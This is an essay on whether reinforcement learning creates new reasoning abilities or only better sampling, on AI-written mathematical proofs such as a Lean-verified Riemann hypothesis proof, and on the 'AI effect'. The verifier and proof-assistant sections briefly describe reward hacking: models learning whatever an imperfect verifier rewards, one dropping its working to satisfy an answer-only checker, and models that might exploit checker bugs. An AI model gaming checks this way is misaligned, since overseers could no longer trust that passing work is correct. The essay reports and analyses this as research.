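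They also compared training with putting a few worked examples in the base model's prompt. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost as high as the trained model's 76.0. On MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems, they raised it from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, only about a third of the gain from training, which brought the score to 61.4.

### Matching a trained model without training

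If training only makes likely answers more likely, some other method of favouring likely answers should work as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling, the usual way of making a model more cautious. Low-temperature sampling favours the most likely token at each step. Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers are identical and open with A, while 60 percent open with B and split evenly between two continuations. Low-temperature sampling favours B because it is the more common opening, but power sampling favours A because the complete A answer has a probability of 40 percent and each complete B answer only 30 percent.

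Nobody can list all possible answers, so the method approximates this by search. The model writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything from there. The method then keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It needs no training or verifier, but it does this ten times for each block of text, which takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

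A base model with 7 billion parameters scored 49.6 percent on MATH-500. Low-temperature sampling raised the score to 69.0 percent, power sampling to 74.8, and reinforcement learning to 78.5. On a programming benchmark, power sampling beat the trained model by 57.3 to 53.7 percent, but this comparison favours power sampling because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. The MATH-500 comparison is fair, and it shows that search produced most of the improvement that training did.

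The result did not carry over to harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied power sampling to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with two base models and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Power sampling gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and its answers were more likely to get stuck in repetition. The trained models scored about 6 to 14 points higher. Favouring probable answers helps only if they tend to be right, and on hard problems they often aren't.

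### Problems the starting model never solved

Training itself has trouble with very hard problems. In GRPO, the most common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training gives it the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, its weight is about +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so training favours the right one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and all the weights are set to zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a problem then contributes nothing to learning. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group in a thousand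 will contain a success.

This explains much of what Yue and colleagues found. Plain reinforcement learning can only build on successes the model already produces fairly often. But this limit comes from the all-or-nothing reward, and researchers have found several ways around it.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used partial credit in training. The experiment used a new programming language, based on an old computer game, in which programs sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. One type of task asks for a program that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Because the language was new, no model could have seen solutions to these tasks. The 4-billion-parameter starting model scored 0 percent with 128 samples per task.

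Ordinary training made no progress, as expected. So the researchers first rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model had improved enough that a program occasionally passed every test. They then rewarded only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps fewer than 1 percent did, and then the success rate rose abruptly. The final model solved 100 percent of the test problems.

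A critic can reply that people supplied the partial credit as a heuristic, like the evaluation function of a chess program. That is a fair point about where the ability came from, but training still gave the model an ability that, for any practical purpose, it had lacked.

The recipe failed on a harder type of task in the same language, where the model never achieved complete success, even with partial credit. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its score rose from near zero to 60–70 percent on combinations of skills it had practised only separately, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

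To make up for the missing successes, Cai and colleagues added a small amount of teaching to reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model 256 times per problem, picked 20 problems it rarely or never solved, and trained it on worked solutions to these before continuing with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, but with plain reinforcement learning it fell by 0.5 points. Because the method included teaching, this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone would have produced the gain. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve.

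A third approach is to train for longer. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. According to Sun and colleagues, the clearest gains came on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions, which the base model had handled poorly. They also warn that such a large mixture of training data makes it hard to isolate how the model learned a new strategy.

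Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided that difficulty by building a model from scratch, so they knew everything it had been trained on. It learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time would exceed that limit.

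With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the starting model solved 17.5 percent of them, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". The researchers could check every shortcut against the rules, and found that the trained model increasingly used valid ones and reused them across problems. They saw the same pattern when they trained an existing language model to simplify logic circuits.

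The starting model could already do each individual step, so one could still say that training only recombined them. A standard that excludes recombination would also exclude most human learning, because people build most new skills out of old ones.

### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang and colleagues examined where in an answer training makes the difference, using a 4-billion-parameter base model, its trained version, and 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each answer, but the researchers inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4 percent of tokens. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent.

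Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model almost always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2 percent. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at predetermined kinds of places cut the score to 4.5 percent. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary words. The benefit seems to depend on making the right choice at the right moment, which no simple rule could reproduce.

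Four percent sounds like very little, but the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so it comes to about 250 choices in each. If a solution depended on 20 of these, and the base model would make each one half the time, it would make all 20 about once in a million attempts. Most of the problems cannot be like that, because with enough samples the base model does as well as the trained one:

| Who writes the answer | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
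|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows reproduce what Yue and colleagues reported. The third complicates that result by showing that the trained model's choices helped find additional solutions. When the trained model was used alone, its answers were so similar each time that this benefit disappeared at large k. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown that training creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

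### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. The base model could already solve 69 percent of the problems in Yue and colleagues' training runs within 256 samples. Training can't add much on the problems the model already solves, and it gets almost no signal from the rest. Sun and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues chose tasks that the starting model nearly always failed but could learn in stages, or by combining steps it had already mastered.

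The length of training also matters, but not by itself. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw combined steps overtake single ones only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a short experiment would have missed the change. In Yue and colleagues' run, however, more training lowered pass@256. That run repeated the same 2,000 problems, whereas ProRL used a much wider mix and took steps to keep the model's answers varied.

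The way a model searches may also affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models on number puzzles and Sudoku. Some learned to try steps and backtrack within one long answer, and others learned to write a solution directly. Reinforcement learning improved the backtracking models whether they had a little computing time or a lot. It made the direct models more accurate on the first attempt, but they gained less from repeated sampling, the same trade-off that Yue and colleagues found.

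Finally, the two sides count different things. Under pass@256, a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts scores the same as one that solves it every time. Varied wrong answers can also raise a model's score, at least on tests like AIME. In 16 attempts at a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers and the trained model 8.0, so the base model had more chances to hit the right number by luck. Nobody has measured how much this helps the base model catch up.

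The objection is mostly right about school and competition mathematics when the model gets a few hundred steps of plain training. It is wrong as a general claim about reinforcement learning, because in some experiments training took a model from almost never solving a type of problem to nearly always solving it. Someone could still argue that the starting model might have succeeded in a million samples, but then the objection no longer predicts that the trained model will fail at anything.

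### Sampling needs a verifier

Even where a base model matches a trained one at pass@256, the two are not equally useful. A pass@k score reflects usefulness only if someone can recognise the right answer among the k. That is easy in a Sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid, and in programming with good tests. It is also easy for researchers who already have the answer key, but a person with a new mathematics problem has no key for picking the right answer out of 256.

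The usual substitute is a vote that accepts the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues report results for 16 samples on each of the 120 AIME problems. The base model produced the right answer at least once on 36 problems, but the vote picked it on only 20. For the trained model, the numbers were 48 and 31. A vote can't find answers that the model reaches only rarely, and those are the answers that make pass@k rise at large k.

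An imperfect verifier has a similar problem. Suppose it accepts every right answer, but also accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If a fraction $p$ of the samples are right, then the chance that an accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If a verifier wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad answers and the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, about half of the accepted answers are right. If the model solves the problem 0.1 percent of the time, only 9 percent are right. Drawing more samples doesn't raise this share, because correct and false acceptances increase in proportion. A verifier therefore has to be more reliable for harder problems, which is one reason search has worked best in games, programming and formal proof.

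Training against an imperfect verifier can make a model worse, because the model learns whatever the verifier rewards. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this failure pervasive and note that as training goes on, the answers a learned verifier has to judge become less like those it was built on. Du and colleagues saw a mild case with a simple checker that read only the final answer. During one long run, the model's solutions to its practice problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to write only the answer, though it still wrote full solutions to new problems.

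Abdulsalam and colleagues could see the effect step by step, since their reward also depended only on the final answer. When they trained a model only on its own successful solutions, it learned many invalid shortcuts that happened to appear in them. Reinforcement learning largely avoided this because it also used failed solutions. An invalid shortcut that appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones becomes less likely.

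### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 set off a public argument about brute force with its results on ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with unfamiliar problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and gets two guesses. GPT-4o, a leading model that did not use long reasoning, had scored about 5 percent.

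Chollet announced that o3 had scored 75.7 percent using 6 samples per task, at about $20 a task. With 1,024 samples it scored 87.5 percent, but used 172 times as much computation, or roughly $3,400 a task at the same rate. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, later raised its cost estimates about tenfold.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told New Scientist that solving the tasks by brute-force computation defeated the purpose of the test. In a 2020 contest, programs that tried out combinations of handwritten grid operations had already solved about half of the hidden tasks between them. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had reached 50 percent on a public set of tasks by having GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each one. He kept the programs that reproduced the example pairs, so the pairs served as a partial verifier.

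Chollet wrote that o3's result was a real advance in adapting to new tasks, not just brute force, and that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced it. He also said that o3 was not yet human-level general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He did think that o3 was searching, and guessed that it explored possible chains of reasoning, guided by some kind of evaluator. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, described the company's reasoning models more simply, as language models trained with reinforcement learning.

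The scores support Chollet on the main point. The model reached most of its score with only six samples, and taking about 170 times as many added 12 points. But each sample ran to about 55,000 tokens, enough to try ideas and drop them, so the sample count understates how much the model searched. OpenAI had also trained the model on most of the public practice tasks, which makes the comparison with GPT-4o less reliable.

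Chollet also predicted that a harder version of the test, then in preparation, might bring o3's score below 30 percent. The foundation released that version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. He was right about o3: the model OpenAI sold to the public under that name scored about 3 percent. In February 2026, however, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on the same test.

A third version, ARC-AGI-3, followed in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the goal by acting. The leading models scored below 1 percent at launch. Given how much ARC-AGI-2 scores changed within a year, that score is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

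### From small open models to the leading ones

Nearly all the language models in these experiments are downloadable and have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 differ from these in ways that matter for the dispute, and their makers publish few details of their training.

The general points about sampling should still hold. A large k inflates scores on tests that a model can pass by guessing, a rare right answer is useless to someone who can't recognise it, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. But a better base model fails less often, so a large model may get plenty of signal from problems that gave a small one none. Companies can also combine reinforcement learning with practice in using tools, partial credit and worked solutions, and the last two each raised pass@k in the experiments above. Yue and colleagues suggested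 that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they had found.

The specific numbers therefore don't apply to leading models. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 problems can't establish that a leading model can do only what its base model could do in 256 tries. The base models behind leading models have also improved, so reinforcement learning can't be assumed to explain what leading models can do.

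Outsiders cannot settle whether training gave a model a new ability or better sampling, because the test requires access to the base model. To find out whether training was necessary for the Jacobian counterexample, for instance, someone would have to sample the base model behind Claude Fable 5 many times on the same problem, and only Anthropic can do that.

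## Computer proofs in mathematics, from the four-colour theorem to the Riemann hypothesis

Anyone can check a finished proof without access to the model that produced it, so mathematicians can settle whether a machine's result is correct and argue separately about whether anybody understands it. They have done this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries are the same colour.

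Appel and Haken supposed that some map needed a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing, for each arrangement, that the smallest such map could not contain it, so no map needs a fifth colour.

Many mathematicians thought that checking so many cases explained nothing. Paul Halmos complained that the proof relied, in effect, on an oracle. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that nobody could read through all the cases, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on something like an experiment. The Fields medallist William Thurston wrote in 1994 that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about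 it.

### Checking without understanding

Doubts about correctness did matter in a later case. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer proof of Johannes Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack equal balls. The mathematician Emily Riehl writes in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that after four years the 12 referees were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check all the computer's calculations.

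Proof assistants remove most of this doubt. Somebody writes out every step of a proof in a formal language, and a program checks each step against the rules of logic. Georges Gonthier did this for the four-colour theorem in 2005, and Hales's team finished the same task for the Kepler conjecture in 2014. Lean is now the best-known proof assistant. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean's users in 2021 to validate and clarify a complicated new proof.

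A proof assistant that never accepts a wrong proof is also an ideal verifier for a language model, however many of the model's attempts fail. But it checks only what somebody has written down, so it can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, which is useless. A model whose only goal is to pass the check might also exploit a bug in the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, therefore sets out tests for AI-written Lean code. One reason for the post was OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that came without Lean code.

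### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after that post, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some easily described exceptions, lie on a single line. The position of these zeros controls how far the prime numbers can stray from a smooth average pattern.

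Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In the announcement, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), he wrote that he had Claude work on combining "two quite different ideas" from a simplified version of the problem. He then guided the work to a setting where the same combination might apply, and near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. Their method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions.

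Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean but no paper explaining the argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought this was probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

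So mathematicians knew within a day that the theorem was true, but they had no readable account of why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge had said that a written version would run to 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The real length was about 60,000 pages, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

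The length of the code does not explain why nobody understood the theorem. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had Claude write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines. Hardly anyone will read those lines either, but specialists have understood Fermat's theorem since Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed its proof in the 1990s. The code for the Riemann hypothesis was written before anyone had that kind of understanding.

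Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, at the same time as Alpöge's proof, which was correct but which nobody could follow at the time. Mathematicians could follow Masullo's argument, but it was wrong. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

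Better accounts of Alpöge's proof soon appeared. By 30 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, with a reading guide. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a 265-page exposition, which three AI systems wrote under his direction, and a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. The complaint that there was nothing to read applied for only days, though it is too early to say how much these accounts have taught anyone.

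### 650 failed ideas

Whether Claude found the proof by searching is a separate question, on which an earlier result gives some evidence. In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, instead raised the known minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model first explored 650 ideas that failed and then coordinated about 60 copies of itself working on parts of the problem, a process that counts as search in the loose sense.

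James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, nevertheless thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one, as TechSpot reported. A person's good idea is still good if it comes after 650 bad ones, and the number of earlier failures doesn't affect what other mathematicians can learn from it.

Almost nobody took the August result as a sign that the full proof was near. Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. This may have been fair about those techniques, but it was a poor guide to what happened over the next three months.

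### Must a proof give people insight?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that the Lean code falls short of what a proof should be. They say proof is special because a reader can, in principle, check it alone, while a scientist usually has to trust other people's measurements. For this to work, a proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas. Formal proofs were supposed to be the ideal behind ordinary ones. Now that machines produce formal proofs in bulk, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians need a different ideal, one that includes insight.

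The part about checking alone is weaker than it looks. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would get through 17 million lines in about 197 days, so a lone reader could in principle check even this proof, but would probably learn very little. Mathematicians constantly rely on theorems they have not checked. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, an argument spread over thousands of pages and several decades that no individual can fully absorb. Mathematicians who use that result are trusting other people, while those who use the Riemann hypothesis can rerun the checkers but then have to trust the software.

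The part about insight is harder to dismiss. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, James Owen Weatherall and Jesse Wolfson argue for a related view, that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as knowledge. The four-colour problem provides a good example of an incorrect proof that had such value. Alfred Kempe published the proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Appel and Haken still built on its ideas almost a century later.

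If a proof must by definition provide insight, though, the Riemann hypothesis had no proof on 20 November and may gain one once enough people have studied the expositions, without anyone changing a line of Alpöge's code. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that. But mathematicians would still need a word for what the code established on the first day, and most already use "proof". The remaining disagreement is about what mathematicians should want. It would be the same if a person had typed all 17 million lines, and it gives no basis for predicting what Claude will fail to do next.

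### The medallists' letter

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on Terence Tao's blog. They began by accepting that language models could now solve major open problems in many fields. They objected that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians see a solution as only a sign of the real goal, "conceptual understanding and insight". A solution used to be good evidence of new ideas because nobody could find one without them. The medallists thought that rapid production of true-or-false answers might now destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop, and that rushed announcements fail to credit earlier work.

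This is a claim about the aims of mathematics and a forecast about mathematicians, with very little about the machines. Maynard signed it a few weeks after praising the August result, so he is very unlikely to have meant that AI has no real ideas.

The best reply came from M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He agreed that understanding matters more than results, but said that universities and journals had rewarded results for decades. He found it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at what mathematicians had chosen to reward. As a remedy, Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit much as a new proof has.

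Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, begins *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) with a story that nevertheless shows what the signatories feared losing. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but by taking differences between successive cubes, and then differences between those differences, he discovered a general rule about powers. He would not have made that discovery if a machine had given him the answer.

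### Tao on digesting proofs

Tao (2026) had made a more careful version of the argument in August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He asks readers to assume that AI can do a reasonable share of research mathematics, then considers what mathematicians want from a solved problem. He starts with the goal "solve as many problems as possible" and finds a fault in each version of it. Solutions may be wrong, so somebody must verify them. Verified solutions may be incomprehensible, so somebody must explain them. Other mathematicians must then accept and use the result, and eventually work it into textbooks in its most natural form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

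AI speeds up the early stages of this process far more than the later ones, so Tao expected results to arrive faster than mathematicians could digest them. He warned that they might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. This happened three months later. Tao would call such a proof incomplete even after formal verification. His practical test is whether the authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

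Unlike the letter, his essay discusses some of what the machines do badly. He says that AI-written proofs often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the new ones, or even obscure them. They can also be too smooth. A human author who struggles with a step usually shows it, through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows where to slow down. He also thinks AI can speed up the textbook stage least, because that stage needs broad agreement among people.

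These are limit claims, and people can test them. Specialists could compare the AI-written expositions of the Riemann proof with human ones, for instance by asking readers to use the method on a new problem. It is encouraging that, according to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the method to further families of functions within ten days of the announcement, although its result still depends on three published theorems. A person or a machine therefore grasped the method well enough to reuse it, which is one reasonable meaning of understanding. There are others, and Boston Review observed that no two philosophers now working on mathematical understanding define it the same way.

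### Machine proofs that people could read

Other AI proofs have been much easier to understand. Claude wrote up the August result on the zeta function as a paper. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then examined the work to understand the results and how they related to earlier research. Channel Insider reported that the company also shared the paper with two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston.

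Some machine proofs are short from the start. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that had resisted mathematicians for 60 years. They had followed Erdős in treating it as a question about probability, but a language model took another route and produced a correct proof less than a page long. Machine proofs are therefore not always opaque. How opaque they are seems to depend on the model, the problem and the effort that people put into rewriting. The objection "it only searched" does not distinguish this proof from the 60,000-page one.

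### Where "search" is the plain description

The record for elliptic curves fits the objection better. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as

$$y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$$

with fixed numbers $a$ and $b$. Its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions that are needed, apart from a finite set of special ones, to generate all the others. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 with the help of a computer search, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29.

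"It is only search" accurately describes the mechanism for finding elliptic curves of record rank. Mathematicians look through promising families of curves and test the candidates, although choosing a promising family takes mathematical insight. But no list of record curves can settle whether ranks can grow without limit. A curve of rank at least 29 rules out a maximum below 29, but the maximum could still be 40, or there could be none. Proving that there is no maximum would require an argument that produces curves of arbitrarily high rank. As with the dominoes on the cut chessboard, this limit applies to searching among curves, not among proofs.

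### The Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 a dismissal of an AI result was correct. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that this badly misrepresented the result. He marks a problem "open" when he does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post after Bloom's reply.

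Finding those papers was useful, since some were obscure and used different terms from the problem. But Weil had claimed new mathematics, and the papers showed that the results were already known. Checking a proof in Lean would not have exposed the mistake, because a proof assistant tests whether an argument is valid, not whether it is new. In another case from the same month, Erdős problem 707 was resolved with a Lean proof written largely by AI, according to the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. The mathematicians behind the proof, Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, discovered that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947.

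The First Proof project rules out lookup by testing AI systems on research problems that working mathematicians have solved but never posted online. Experts referee the answers. Tao reports that in the second batch, tested on models available in May 2026, for seven of the ten problems at least one of four AI systems gave an acceptable solution. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars. These results show that, within months of the October episode, language models could do more than find old proofs.

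### From "it cannot" to "it does not count"?

Public doubts about AI's mathematical ability were easier to find before 2026. After AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a mathematics professor asked in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* whether AI would replace mathematicians, and answered, "I'm still waiting for the proof." By September 2026 the medallists accepted that AI had the ability but objected to its effect on mathematics.

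It is much harder to find a person who moved from one objection to the other. The nearest cases are Scholze and Tao. Both endorsed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. The Next Web reports that the declaration's advice to policymakers includes "Don't believe the hype", because companies have an incentive to overstate what their products can do. That warning is about exaggeration and does not claim that machines cannot do mathematics. Three months later both men signed the letter that credits those products with solving major problems. Scholze had already said in June, in a statement quoted in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

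Others had also stated their standard in advance, rather than inventing a new requirement when a machine met the old one. On Science Friday, the mathematician Steven Strogatz predicted that computers would soon produce correct mathematics that people could not understand. Riehl agreed that an oracle that only sorted true theorems from false ones would leave mathematicians unsatisfied. Thurston and Halmos had said much the same about the four-colour proof decades before language models existed.

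The profession's rewards, however, went mainly to whoever proved a theorem first, as Doğan pointed out. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from before AI and that the institute had not decided whether to pay (quoted in Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

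## How people change their standards for intelligence

AI researchers have complained for decades that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. They call this the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, a history of the field, Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who said of each success, from checkers onwards, that it was not thinking. She also noticed an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed the AI programs that worked, leaving AI researchers with the problems nobody had solved.

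People usually quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version of the complaint as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said that he had defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. The popular wording is about the name of a research field. Bankers, for example, can stop calling their cheque readers AI without changing their view of what intelligence is. Tesler's own wording describes people who keep making the status claim, each time about a new ability.

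McCorduck's chorus of critics is weak evidence that anyone changes their standards, because its members may never have agreed with each other. *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (Ensmenger 2011) quotes Herbert Simon's 1958 statement that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1997 McDermott noticed many people rushing to say that Deep Blue was not intelligent. If those people had never shared Simon's view, they had not changed their standards. Better evidence comes from what the same person said before and after a machine succeeded.

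### The same people, before and after

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, is the clearest case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess if chess was all it could do. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of its first match with Garry Kasparov. The Spokesman-Review reported Hofstadter's reaction: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but thought chess could be played without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

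Hofstadter downgraded chess because a machine had won a single game, in a match it went on to lose. But his 1979 prediction had included a second test, which Deep Blue failed because it could not talk about poetry or anything else. Hofstadter had to give up either his belief that chess takes general intelligence or his view of what general intelligence is. He gave up the belief about chess, which was the reasonable choice. He also doesn't dismiss everything that machines do. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that progress in AI had shaken some of his core beliefs and that he expected machines to eclipse people soon.

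Kasparov's opinion of chess computers moved in both directions. According to Scientific American (1990), someone asked him at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov wrote that he had his first glimpse of artificial intelligence in the opening game of his 1996 match against Deep Blue, when it pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. He called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", because he saw no forced way for the machine to win the pawn back and would have needed instinct to play it himself.

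After Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a game against him, Garry Kasparov learned that it had simply calculated far enough to see that it would recover the pawn. In an essay about the game, he wondered whether a move is intelligent if a machine plays it for completely different reasons from his own. By 2017, in his book *Deep Thinking*, he was comparing Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

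The move was just as good after Kasparov found out how the machine had chosen it. But he had reason to reconsider what it showed, because he had wrongly taken it as a sign that the machine could judge a position without calculating. Correcting that mistake does not settle whether calculating that far ahead is itself a kind of intelligence. Kasparov may not be the best judge of that question, since he lost a famous match to the machine.

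### McCarthy and the fruit flies

AI's supporters have played down its successes too, as John McCarthy did. He liked the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, a reference to the fruit fly on which geneticists did many of their experiments. In his notes for *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence* (1982), McCarthy explained that chess is a suitable setting for much of the experimental work on making machines behave intelligently.

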